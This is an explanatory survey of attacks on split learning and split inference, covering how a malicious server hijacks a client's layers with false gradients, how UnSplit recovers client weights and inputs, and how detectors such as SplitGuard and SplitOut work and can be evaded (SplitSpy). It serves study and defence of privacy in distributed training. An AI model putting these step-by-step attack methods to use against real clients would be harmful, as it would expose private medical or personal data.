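# Recovering hidden layers in split learning and split inference

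## How a network is split and what it means to recover a layer

Split learning trains one neural network across two or more parties, each of which holds some of the layers. Split inference divides a trained model the same way. Usually a client, such as a hospital or a phone, has private data and runs the first few layers, while a server with more computing power runs the rest. The client keeps its data and sends the server only the output of its last layer. *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) proposed split learning for fields such as health care and finance, where institutions are often not allowed to pool their records.

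Much of the research on its security concerns input reconstruction, in which the server tries to recover the client's data from those outputs. A related question is whether one party can rebuild, replace or steer the part of the network that the other party holds. Keeping the layers partly secret was a goal from the start. Gupta and Raskar required the server to control the architecture and withhold some of the weights needed for inference. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025), a review of attacks, lists the confidentiality of each party's model among the main goals of split learning. Companies that sell large language models also have a commercial motive for secrecy. Split inference lets them keep most of the model on their own machines, as *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) points out.

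### One step across the cut

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, usually adds a constant, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The client runs the first layers, f₁, and the server runs the rest, f₂, so the whole network computes f₂(f₁(x)) for an input x. The cut is the point where the client's layers end and the server's begin. The values in the vector z = f₁(x) that crosses the cut are the cut activations, which many papers call smashed data.

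In one training step of Gupta and Raskar's protocol, the client runs a batch of inputs through f₁ and sends the output z to the server along with the correct labels. The server computes the prediction f₂(z) and a loss L, which measures the error. It then works backwards through its own layers, computes how L changes with each of its weights, and adjusts them. This backward pass ends at the cut with ∂L/∂z, the cut gradients, which the server returns to the client. The client uses the chain rule to compute the gradient for its own weights θ₁, ∂L/∂θ₁ = (∂L/∂z)(∂z/∂θ₁), and updates them. With the same starting weights and data order, the result is identical to training on one machine.

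An inference step runs only the forward pass. The client sends z, and the server computes the answer and returns it. The server sends back no gradients, and no weights change.

| | The client sees | The server sees |
|---|---|---|
| Training step | inputs, labels, its own weights, z, ∂L/∂z | z, labels, its own weights, the prediction, the loss, ∂L/∂z |
| Inference step | inputs, its own weights, z, the answer | z, its own weights, the answer |

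Neither party sees the other's weights, but each receives numbers that depend on them. The server receives the cut activations, which depend on the client's weights, and the client receives the cut gradients, which depend on the server's. Both are long vectors, so each party gets many more numbers per example than a customer of an online model, who gets a label or a few scores.

### The main arrangements

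The protocol above is the two-part split. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of radiology centres that each run the first layers on their own images while a server trains the rest. When there are several clients, they take turns, each starting from the previous client's weights. The client layers are therefore secret from the server but not from the other clients.

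In a U-shaped split, the client holds both the first and the last layers. The server runs the middle layers and sends their output back to the client, which computes the loss without sharing its labels. This suits a hospital whose labels are diagnoses. Keeping labels private matters even more for language models, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, because the label for each position is the next token of the same text, so a client that sends its labels reveals the text. The U-shaped split doubles the traffic, because activations and gradients cross two cuts instead of one.

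Split federated learning removes the waiting by having clients train in parallel. In *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020), each client, such as a hospital or a networked medical device, trains its own copy of the client layers, and a main server trains the remaining layers. A separate "fed server" averages the client copies and sends the average back to every client.

Vertical federated learning covers the case where the parties hold different data about the same people. For example, a bank and a retailer with customers in common might build a credit model together. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. The parties match their records, and each runs a bottom model on its own features. The party with the labels feeds all the outputs into a top model and returns a separate gradient to each party. Even after training, every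 party must take part in each prediction. In some versions the top model is a fixed formula with nothing to train, so there are no hidden weights above the cut to recover.

In split inference, a user's device runs the first few blocks of a model and a server runs the rest. For example, someone could type a medical question into a phone that cannot hold a full language model. In a U-shaped split, the device also runs the last layers. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that runs the first two and last two of Mistral 7B's 32 layers on a local machine and the other 28 in the cloud. The local machine sends the cloud 4,096 numbers for each token.

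### Four results under one name

Papers use the terms "recovering", "stealing" and "extracting" layers for quite different things, and surveys do not always clear up the confusion. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak et al., 2025) has no separate class for recovering layers and lists "functionality stealing" as a method of reconstructing data. Four outcomes need separate names. To define them, suppose the server is the attacker and f₁ is its target.

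Recovering the *exact weights* means that the server obtains the value of every parameter in θ₁. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, studied attackers who can only query a trained model. They dismissed this goal as impossible for many kinds of network, for reasons explained in the next part of this section.

The server recovers *the same function* if it obtains some f₁′ with f₁′(x) = f₁(x) for every possible x, even if the weights differ. For half a network, a weaker version requires only that the final outputs agree, so that f₂(f₁′(x)) = f₂(f₁(x)). This can hold even when f₁′ and f₁ differ, because f₂ may discard information. If the first server layer maps 1,000 numbers to 100, the activations at the cut can change in at least 900 independent directions without affecting the final output. Testing cannot establish equality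 on all inputs, and Jagielski and colleagues showed that checking it is NP-hard in general, even with access to both sets of weights. Experiments therefore report agreement on a sample of inputs.

The server trains its own substitute layers, f₁′, so that f₂(f₁′(x)) performs the task on ordinary data. Papers call such layers shadow, clone, pseudo-client, simulator or surrogate models. They may behave quite differently from f₁ on unusual inputs, but they are enough for the server to run the service without the client.

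In *control*, f₁ stays on the client, and the server decides what f₁ learns through the gradients it sends back across the cut. The server doesn't need to know any of the weights in θ₁, but this works only while the client is still updating its layers.

An attacker who recovered a layer's exact weights would also have its function, and a layer with the same function would be a perfect substitute. Control is separate from these three goals, because an attacker can gain complete control without recovering the weights, the function or a substitute.

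### Accuracy and fidelity

Two measures describe how good a rebuilt model is. Accuracy is how often it gives the right answer. Fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong.

Suppose a spam filter sorts ten emails and gets emails 1, 2 and 3 wrong, while a copy of it gets emails 4, 5 and 6 wrong. Both have an accuracy of 70%, but they give the same answer only on emails 7 to 10, so the copy's fidelity is 40%. In general, two models that each have accuracy a are both right on at least a share 2a − 1 of the inputs, so fidelity cannot be lower than that. At 90% accuracy, it can be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

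Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained image classifiers on the same labelled set of small clothing pictures, varying the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The models were about 90% accurate on test images and agreed with each other on 93.4% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on only 81 or 82%, so they shared many of their mistakes. Fixing both sources of randomness raised agreement only to 93.7%, because graphics processors introduce small variations. On uniformly random inputs, models with different seeds agreed about 60% of the time, so high agreement on familiar data is weak evidence that a copy computes the same function as the original.

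These figures come from attackers who learn from final outputs. A party to a split protocol also sees the intermediate values passed at the cut, which give it a more detailed target to match.

### Why exact weights are rarely determined

Consider two layers without constants, f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x). Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the hidden units, and replace W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the short proof:

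W₂Pᵀ ReLU(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP ReLU(W₁x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the function unchanged. So does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive c and dividing its outgoing weights by c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). For example, a unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 turns an input of 1 into 6, and so does a unit with weights 4 and 1.5. A hidden ReLU layer of width d therefore has d! orderings of its units and d free scale factors, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026).

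*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues ways to change the weights of other components without changing the network's output. The weights into and out of a tanh unit can all change sign together, but they can't be rescaled. In the attention layers of language models, the standard formula uses the "query" and "key" weight matrices only through their product, so any invertible matrix can be multiplied into one if its inverse is multiplied into the other. For queries and keys of length 64, that gives 4,096 free numbers per attention head. Some ReLU networks also have units that never switch on and so contribute nothing, and many settings of those units' weights have the same effect.

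Uncertainty about the order and scale of a layer's units does not protect the function it computes. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) reports that, where order and scale are the only freedoms, an attacker can often recover everything else. A fully connected layer of N units has N! equivalent configurations, and an attacker needs to find only one because they all compute the same function. Gupta and Raskar nevertheless based a security argument on this count, reasoning that a server would need longer than the age of the universe to search through the configurations of a 4,096-unit layer for the client's weights. The count is correct, but it shows only that the server cannot know which of many equivalent sets of weights the client holds, and that knowledge is useless for most purposes. Thapa and colleagues made a weaker version of the claim, calling it "highly unlikely" that a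 server could infer the client's weights if the client's fully connected layers are large enough.

### The cut fixes the coordinates

The cut also takes some of the freedom away. Regard f₁ as a network in its own right, with the cut as its output layer. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) defines reordering and rescaling for hidden layers only, since a change to the input or output layer would change the function. The units at the cut therefore have a definite order and scale. If f₁ is one layer deep, it has no hidden units at all and this freedom vanishes. (A server that lacks the inputs has a different difficulty, since one activation fits many pairs of weights and inputs.)

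Substitute layers must use these coordinates. If the server layers learned to read a certain feature from unit 17, a substitute that puts it in unit 42 will fail, however good its features are. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out that plugging the bottom of one network into the top of another does not work even if the two networks differ only in the order of their units. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) reports the same failure in image autoencoders, which compress a picture and then rebuild it. Joining the compressing half from one training run to the rebuilding half from another produced wrong pictures. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that the error after joining was 5 to 35 times lower in models that describe each input by its similarity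 to a fixed set of reference examples, which removes the arbitrary coordinates.

Repairing the mismatch usually takes little training. Bansal and colleagues inserted one small linear layer between the halves and trained only that layer. Halves of image classifiers with the same design but different random starts then worked together with at most about 3 percentage points of extra error. The mismatch therefore prevents someone from connecting layers from elsewhere unchanged, but it is much less of an obstacle to a party that can train an adapter, and a server in a split protocol receives activations in the right coordinates with every batch.

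### Passive and active attackers

A passive attacker, also called honest-but-curious or semi-honest, follows the protocol and only analyses what it legitimately receives. It may still do a lot of work in private, including training substitute layers. An active attacker departs from the protocol, for example by returning false gradients. Khan and Michalas note that active attacks give more control, but passive ones are harder to detect. Vertical federated learning uses these words differently, and its "active party" is the one with the labels.

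A passive attacker can still know a lot about the network. The server that Fan and Wang study is strictly passive, but it knows every weight in the client layers and lacks only the input. Attack papers also differ in how much auxiliary data (examples that resemble the private training data) they assume the attacker has, and in whether they assume it knows the architecture on the other side. These assumptions often affect the result as much as the attacker's conduct does.

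### The distance correlation penalty

One defence recurs in many of the attack papers. Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, train the network to make the cut activations less statistically dependent on the inputs. For a batch of inputs X with cut activations Z, true labels Y_true and predictions Y, the loss is

α₁·DCOR(X, Z) + α₂·CCE(Y_true, Y)

CCE is categorical cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, and the weights α₁ and α₂ set the balance between privacy and accuracy. When α₁ = 0, the formula reduces to normal training.

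DCOR is the distance correlation. To compute it for a batch of n examples, take the distance between every pair of inputs, aᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖. From each entry of this table subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table, which gives Aᵢⱼ. Do the same with the activations to get Bᵢⱼ. Then

dCov(X, Z) = √( Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / n² )

DCOR(X, Z) = dCov(X, Z) / √( dCov(X, X) · dCov(Z, Z) )

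Distance correlation is high when inputs that lie far apart also have activations that lie far apart. Unlike ordinary correlation, it also detects nonlinear dependence. The client has both the inputs X and the activations Z, so it can compute the penalty without the server.

In one of the NoPeek experiments, the distance correlation fell from 0.6 to 0.22 while accuracy fell much less, and images that a decoder network rebuilt from the activations became hard to recognise. Vepakomma and colleagues tested the defence against such reconstruction but excluded model extraction from their threat model. The penalty discourages activations that resemble the inputs, but it has no term for how easily another network could learn to produce the same activations, so a low distance correlation does not guarantee that f₁ is hard to copy.

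## Feature-space hijacking by an active server

In split training, the client updates its layers with whatever gradients the server returns, and it cannot check that they come from the agreed task. In *Unleashing the Tiger*, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) used this to attack the client's data. Their malicious server drops the task and sends gradients that train the client layers to produce activations it can already decode. They called this the feature-space hijacking attack. The feature space is the set of possible cut activations.

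The server needs auxiliary data of the same kind as the client's, such as photographs of faces if the client trains on faces. This data can be unlabeled and need not overlap with the client's. The server does not need to know the client's architecture or weights, or what the network is for.

### Three losses and one round

The server trains three networks of its own. An encoder E turns an input into a vector of the same size as the client's cut activations, and a decoder G turns such a vector back into an input. A discriminator D takes a vector and estimates the probability that it came from E rather than from the client layers f₁. Below, x_pub is a batch of auxiliary data and x_priv is a batch of the client's private data.

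The first loss trains the encoder and decoder together. It is the mean squared error (MSE) between the auxiliary images and their reconstructions:

L_EG = MSE( G(E(x_pub)), x_pub )

When this is small, G inverts E. The second loss trains the discriminator, and it falls as D gives high values to the encoder's vectors and low values to the client's:

L_D = log(1 − D(E(x_pub))) + log D(f₁(x_priv))

The third loss trains the client layers, and it falls as the discriminator mistakes their output for the encoder's:

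L_client = log(1 − D(f₁(x_priv)))

If D gives a client vector a probability of 0.1, for example, this loss is log 0.9, or about −0.1. If the client layers change so that D gives 0.9, the loss drops to log 0.1, or about −2.3.

One training round goes as follows.

1. The client runs a private batch through f₁ and sends the activations z = f₁(x_priv), as the protocol requires.
2. The server draws a batch of auxiliary data and updates E and G to reduce L_EG.
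3. The server feeds both E(x_pub) and z to the discriminator and updates D to reduce L_D.
4. The server computes L_client from D(z), works backwards through D to the cut, and sends the client ∂L_client/∂z. An honest server would have sent the gradient of the task loss, computed through f₂.
5. The client applies the chain rule and updates its weights θ₁ as usual.

The false gradients have the correct size and format. After enough rounds, the client's activations fall in the same region as the encoder's, and the server can approximately reconstruct the private input by applying G to any z.

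The server does not have the private inputs x, so it cannot use the simpler objective of minimising the distance between f₁(x) and E(x) for each one. The discriminator can only compare one collection of vectors with another. Pasquini and colleagues therefore describe the result as a match between feature spaces, which is weaker than a match between functions. In principle, f₁ could map a picture of a bag to the vector that E uses for a shoe, and the discriminator could still fail to distinguish the two collections.

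A U-shaped split does not prevent the attack. The server can send made-up inputs to the client's last layers and ignore the gradients that come back. It can also train an extra network to supply those inputs, so that the loss the client computes falls as it would in honest training. The attack also applies to split federated learning, where it may work better because the server receives activations from many clients at once.

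### How accurate the reconstructions are

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack mainly on four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), handwritten characters (Omniglot) and celebrity faces (CelebA). The client held each dataset's training images, and the server used the validation images as auxiliary data. The server recovered accurate copies of the digits and clothing within about 1,000 rounds, while Omniglot took about 2,000 and the faces about 3,000. With 64 images per batch, 1,000 rounds is roughly one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images. Splitting the network at a deeper layer slowed the attack but barely changed the final error. The server can prolong training if it needs more rounds, because clients decide when to stop based on the validation error it reports.

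Pasquini and colleagues plotted their reconstruction errors as curves, but two later groups reran the attack and reported numbers. *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma and colleagues) reports errors for sample images. *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) reports average structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of image quality on which identical pictures score 1. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

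| Private images | MSE, Fu and colleagues | SSIM, Fu and colleagues | SSIM, Erdoğan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.133 | 0.752 | 0.846 |
| Fashion-MNIST | – | – | 0.677 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.172 | 0.701 | 0.519 |
| CIFAR-100 | – | – | 0.234 |
| CelebA | 0.223 | 0.663 | – |
| ImageNet | 0.289 | 0.451 | – |

Reconstruction quality drops as the images become more varied, and the two groups' results differ considerably on CIFAR-10. The attack works very well on digits and faces, but the CIFAR-100 figure suggests that a server can't always recover precise copies.

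### Mismatched auxiliary data

The attack can work even when the server's images don't closely resemble the client's. Pasquini and colleagues attacked CelebA using UTKFace, a face collection with a much wider range of ages and ethnicities, and the error hardly changed. In the reverse setup, with only CelebA's celebrity faces as auxiliary data, the server rebuilt pictures of infants, which CelebA lacks. In another test, they removed one digit at a time from the server's copy of MNIST. The error on the missing digit was only slightly higher than on the others, except for zero, where it rose more.

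In a harder test, the server's auxiliary data had only 10 classes of object while the client's private data had 200, so the server had never seen about 95% of the client's classes. The reconstructions had altered colours and missing details but were still recognisable.

Gawron and Stubbings (2022), in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, found a clearer failure when they removed bags from the server's clothing images: the attack reconstructed some of the client's bags as shoes. The discriminator allows this error because it has no information about which private image produced which vector. A reconstruction is therefore partly a guess based on the auxiliary data, so even a sharp image can be wrong.

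### What the server obtains

By the end of the attack, the server can read the client's inputs and has complete control over what the client layers learn. It can also use that control for other purposes. Pasquini and colleagues replaced the decoder with a simple classifier and inferred the sex of people in private photographs with over 90% accuracy. On a set of 40 people, the same method identified every face correctly. Erdoğan and colleagues describe a variant that plants a backdoor by training the client layers to respond to a hidden trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image.

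The client spends its training imitating the server's encoder E, so the layers that honest training would have produced never exist for the server to obtain. The server can invert f₁ only because it chose the function that f₁ would learn. E may well be a good substitute for the hijacked layers, but the server had E all along and learned nothing about the client's model by making the client copy it. In a passive attack, the server instead trains a substitute to copy the client, so it does learn about layers that the client will go on to use.

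Later work treats hijacking similarly. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) objects that the attack gets the data only by making the client's layers useless. Erdoğan and colleagues name UnSplit and PCAT as attacks that steal the client's model, but leave out hijacking.

A server could still end up with a useful model. In the two-part split it also receives the labels, so it could pair them with the reconstructed images and train a complete network. The quality of that network would depend on the quality of the reconstructions, and it would not particularly resemble the model the client meant to train.

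### The distance correlation penalty

The client computes the NoPeek penalty itself, but this gives it little useful control over what its layers learn during the attack. Pasquini and colleagues tested the penalty on MNIST with its weight, α₁, between 100 and 10,000. It stopped the attack only at very high values, where it outweighs every other training signal and the client's layers could not have learned anything from an honest server either.

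The server can still counter the penalty by enlarging its gradients, because the client's weight updates depend on the sum of the penalty's gradient and the gradients from the server. Multiplying the attack loss by 25 was enough to overcome even the impractically large values of α₁. The client could cap the size of the gradients it accepts, but this would also weaken an honest server's training.

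The server can also satisfy the penalty and still recover the inputs. Pasquini and colleagues trained an encoder and decoder on CelebA to minimise reconstruction error and distance correlation together. The correlation fell as low as it did in a network trained only to minimise it, but the decoder could rebuild the images. A neural network can store an image in ways that distance correlation does not measure. If an attacker uses such an encoder as the target, the attack and the client's own defence both train the client's network to lower the distance correlation.

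### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can influence the finished weights. To do this, the client clips each gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise before updating f₁. A smaller privacy parameter ε gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise.

Gawron and Stubbings ran the hijacking attack against a client that trained this way on MNIST. With ε = 10, the reconstructions were poor after 10,000 rounds but very accurate after 100,000. At ε = 0.5, a much stricter setting, the error after 100,000 rounds was considerably higher but still falling steadily. They concluded that differential privacy can at most delay the attack.

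The privacy guarantee from adding noise to the weight updates protects people whose records might otherwise be extracted from the trained weights. The noise does not hide the activations, which the server in split learning receives directly for each record. If the client's layers can still learn a useful task despite the noise, they can also learn the attacker's task.

The noise also makes honestly trained models less accurate. Fu and colleagues report that an honestly trained CIFAR-10 model was 83.4% accurate without noise, 74.9% with ε = 10 and 66.0% with ε = 0.5. The delay may still help a client that is also checking for an attack, since it gives the client more time to notice.

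### SplitGuard's wrong labels

Pasquini and colleagues expected detection to be difficult because the client never has the whole network and cannot test it. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) showed that the client can't detect the attack by training a small classifier on its own activations to see whether they are still useful for the task. On MNIST, such a classifier reached about 92% accuracy whether the server was training honestly or on random labels. Hijacked activations must contain plenty of information about the input for the server to decode them.

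SplitGuard instead tests whether the server's gradients depend on the labels. Occasionally, the client sends a batch with random labels and discards the resulting update. An honest server's gradients should change sharply on such a batch, since learning the wrong labels means unlearning the right ones. The hijacking loss doesn't use labels, so a hijacker's gradients should look the same as before.

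The client collects the gradients from wrongly labelled batches in a set F and those from regular batches in a set R, which it splits at random into R₁ and R₂. It computes the angle θ between the summed gradients of two sets, and the difference d between their average lengths. These give

S = [ θ(F,R)·d(F,R) − θ(R₁,R₂)·d(R₁,R₂) ] / [ d(F,R) + d(R₁,R₂) + ε ]

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first product measures how far the wrong labels changed the gradients, and the second measures how much the gradients vary anyway. A final step maps S to a score between 0 and 1. Honest servers scored close to 1 in the experiments, and hijackers stayed below about 0.8.

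With a threshold of 0.9, SplitGuard detected the attack in all 100 hijacked runs on each of four datasets. The false alarm rate depended on how the client used the scores. A "fast" rule raises the alarm at the first low score after an early starting point. A "voting" rule averages the scores in groups of five and raises the alarm only when most of the averages are low.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
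|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast rule: false alarms | 1% | 9% | 20% | 90% |
| Fast rule: share of first pass before detection | 1.6% | 1.6% | 11% | 12% |
| Voting rule: false alarms | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Voting rule: share of first pass before detection | 55% | 55% | 70% | 65% |

Under the fast rule, the attacker had recovered little more than noise when the client stopped training. The voting rule gives the attacker much longer, but the CIFAR images rebuilt by the time the client stopped still lacked their distinguishing features. The fast rule is useless on CIFAR-100, where it would make the client stop training with nine out of ten honest servers. This happens because the network learns that task slowly, and wrong labels make little difference to the gradients until it has learned something.

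Fu and colleagues then built an attack, SplitSpy, that evades SplitGuard's test. The server separately trains an honest model, uses it to spot examples whose labels look wrong, and answers those honestly while hijacking the rest. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, SplitGuard's scores for this server fell within the range for honest ones, and the reconstructions were about as good as in the original attack. SplitGuard's designers had foreseen that a server might recognise the test batches, and suggested randomising fewer labels per batch and keeping the labels on the client. Fu and colleagues reply that a server can often infer hidden labels from other signals.

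### Detectors that only watch the gradients

Fu and colleagues' own detector, the Gradients Scrutinizer, compares the gradients for individual examples within a batch, without sending any false data that the server could spot. In honest classification, two examples with the same label tend to receive more similar gradients than two with different labels. Under hijacking, this difference should largely vanish.

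The client measures the similarity of each pair of gradients by the cosine of the angle between them, then combines three quantities into one score. The first is the gap between the average similarities of same-label and different-label pairs. The second is how much the two groups' similarity ranges overlap. The third is how erratically the averages change from step to step, which is included because training against a discriminator is usually less stable than training a classifier.

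Fu and colleagues also offer a proof that the expected gradients under hijacking are the same for every label. The proof relies on the fact that the loss formula doesn't contain labels. This is not quite enough, because the gradients also depend on the activations, which can differ between images with different labels. The evidence for the detector is therefore mainly experimental.

Fu and colleagues set the threshold on Fashion-MNIST and then applied it unchanged to MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet. The detector flagged the hijacker at step 59 on all four, the earliest it could reach a decision. The rebuilt CIFAR-10 images had an error of 0.533 at that step, compared with 0.172 when the attack ran to completion. The detector also caught SplitSpy and four attacks designed to make the false gradients depend on labels. Fu and colleagues show score curves for these tests but do not give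 true and false alarm rates over many repeated runs, so the results are hard to compare directly with SplitGuard's.

Erdoğan and colleagues do report such rates for SplitOut. Before training begins, the client trains a complete network, including its own copy of the server layers, on about 1% of its data and keeps the gradients as examples of honest behaviour. It then applies a standard outlier-detection method to the gradients the server sends. In 100 runs per dataset, SplitOut detected every instance of the original attack, SplitSpy and the backdoor variant within about the first 1.3% of the first pass through the data. False alarm rates were 0% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 2% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. When the server mixed honest and false gradients equally, the client still detected the attack in at least 98% of runs.

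The method assumes that the client knows the architecture of the server layers, but the server's operator may refuse to reveal it to keep the model private. An approximate copy may be enough. In one test, the client detected every attack using a stand-in network with 1.8 million weights, compared with 3.3 million in the real one. But the client had to train the stand-in on 75% of its data to keep false alarms on the CIFAR sets to 4–6%, and doing that much training itself removes much of the reason for using a server.

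All three detectors have been tested against servers that attack from the first round. Erdoğan and colleagues warn that a server could train honestly at first and start hijacking later, when even honest gradients may no longer resemble the early ones SplitOut uses for comparison.

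## UnSplit's joint search for the client's layers and inputs

*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) describes an attack that, unlike hijacking, needs no auxiliary data or false gradients. The server follows the protocol exactly, so the client cannot distinguish it from an honest one. It knows only the architecture of the client layers (their type, size and order), not their weights. From the cut activations, it tries to work out both the private inputs and the weights that processed them.

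Assuming that the server knows the client's architecture is often realistic. A researcher who trains a model with several hospitals may well know which standard network they use, and an app developer may know what runs on users' phones. The attack doesn't use the labels or the server's layers, so it works the same way in a two-part split and a U-shaped one. Clients who take turns look like a single client to the server, because each continues from the previous one's weights.

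### Two objectives and alternating steps

The server creates a clone of the client layers, f̃₁, with random weights θ̃₁, and a guessed input x̃. It has observed the cut activations z = f₁(θ₁, x), and it looks for a guess that reproduces them. It has one objective for the input and another for the weights:

x̃* = argmin over x̃ of MSE( f̃₁(θ̃₁, x̃), z ) + λ·TV(x̃)

θ̃₁* = argmin over θ̃₁ of MSE( f̃₁(θ̃₁, x̃), z )

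TV is the total variation of an image, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(x) = Σ √( |xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ|² + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ|² )

Random noise has a higher total variation than a smooth picture, so penalising total variation steers the search towards inputs that look like pictures. The penalty's weight, λ, was 0.1 for the three shallowest cuts and 1 for deeper ones.

The search goes as follows.

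1. The server holds the clone's weights fixed and takes a number of gradient steps on the guessed input.
2. It holds the input fixed and takes a number of gradient steps on the clone's weights.
3. It repeats both steps until the clone's output is close enough to z.

Erdoğan and colleagues tried updating the input and the weights together, but this often gave poor results. A case with one weight and one input suggests why. Suppose the target activation is 6 and the current guesses for the weight and input are both 2, so their product is 4. Changing either guess to 3 would reach the target, but changing both gives 9, which is further from 6 than 4 was. Alternating between the two avoids this because each correction starts from the result of the last one.

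On a personal computer, the search took one to five minutes per image. At one minute each, MNIST's 60,000 training images would take about six weeks on that machine. However, a server could search for many images in parallel and may not need all of them.

### Why one activation cannot separate weights from inputs

The server observes one quantity and has to explain it with two unknowns. Suppose the first client layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. For any invertible matrix A,

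(WA⁻¹)(Ax) = W(A⁻¹A)x = Wx

The weights WA⁻¹ and the input Ax therefore give the same activation as W and x. Later layers receive the same numbers in both cases, so adding more layers does not reveal which pair is real.

In the following example, a layer has two inputs and two outputs. The first alternative uses A = [1 1; 0 1] and the second uses A = [1 −1; 0 1], where semicolons separate the rows.

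| | Weights | Input | Activation | Difference between the two inputs | Activation for a new input (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client | [1 2; 0 1] | (3, 1) | (5, 1) | 2 | (5, 2) |
| First alternative | [1 1; 0 1] | (4, 1) | (5, 1) | 3 | (3, 2) |
| Second alternative | [1 3; 0 1] | (2, 1) | (5, 1) | 1 | (7, 2) |

All three rows produce the observed activation (5, 1) exactly. A server that settled on either alternative would have an error of zero and no reason to keep searching, but its clone would give the wrong output for the next real input.

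Collecting more activations does not help the server in this example. If it replaces every private input x with Ax, the single weight matrix WA⁻¹ still reproduces every activation. The server needs some other reason to prefer one pair of weights and inputs over the rest.

### What the image prior and the architecture rule out

The total variation term is one such reason. Most matrices A scramble a picture into something like noise, which the term penalises heavily. But the penalty is lowest for the smoothest input, which is not necessarily the true one. If the two inputs in the example are neighbouring pixels, their total variation is the difference in the fifth column, and it is lower for the second alternative than for the client's real input.

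The term also favours faint images. For any c between 0 and 1, scaling the input x to cx multiplies its total variation by c, and changing the weights from W to W/c keeps the output the same. If the search ran to its limit, it would produce an almost blank image and enormous weights. In practice the server stops long before that, so the result depends partly on where the search started and how long it ran.

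Knowing the architecture narrows the search much more. In a fully connected layer, every entry of W is free, so A can be any invertible matrix. For a 28 × 28 pixel MNIST picture, A has 784² = 614,656 free entries. Erdoğan and colleagues attacked convolutional networks, whose first layers apply the same small filters at every position in the picture. The clone has the same structure, so WA⁻¹ must also consist of small repeated filters, which rules out almost every choice of A.

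The server still can't determine the picture's contrast, as described above. In colour pictures, it also can't determine how the red, green and blue channels were mixed, because the filters can undo any invertible 3 × 3 mixing of the colours. Finally, it can't distinguish a picture from its negative. If pixel values x range from 0 to 1 and each filter adds a constant b, then replacing x with 1 − x, the filter weights w with −w, and b with b + Σw leaves the activation unchanged. The smoothness term doesn't resolve this, because a picture and its negative have the same total variation.

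Once the architecture has excluded most choices of A, the size of the activations matters. In *LightSplit*, Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues (2026) later ran the attack on a small network for images of digits and clothing. Its client layers send 1,152 numbers per image if the cut follows the first pooling step (which shrinks the picture by keeping the largest value in each small patch), and 1,024 if it follows the second ReLU. Each image has only 784 unknown pixels, so at either cut the server receives more numbers than there are pixels, and the surplus can help determine the weights. This count overstates the surplus, because ReLU turns many of the values into zeros, which carry little information.

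### How well the clones worked

Erdoğan and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained the client's network on the full training set, then attacked it at six successive cuts. For each cut they drew five random sets of ten images, ran the attack on each set, and averaged the results. They measured the clone's accuracy on each dataset's test images.

| Depth of the cut | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
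|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 98% | 88% | 71% |
| 1 | 97.45% | 86.11% | 58.03% |
| 2 | 95.69% | 84.34% | 54.02% |
| 3 | 93.75% | 81.24% | 55.15% |
| 4 | 76.27% | 66.17% | 43.69% |
| 5 | 65.27% | 11.54% | 46.75% |
| 6 | 63.3% | 16.12% | 18.54% |

All three datasets have ten classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. At shallow cuts, the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST clones were almost as accurate as the original. At depth 5, the Fashion-MNIST clone was barely better than guessing, and the CIFAR-10 clone at depth 6 was nearly as inaccurate.

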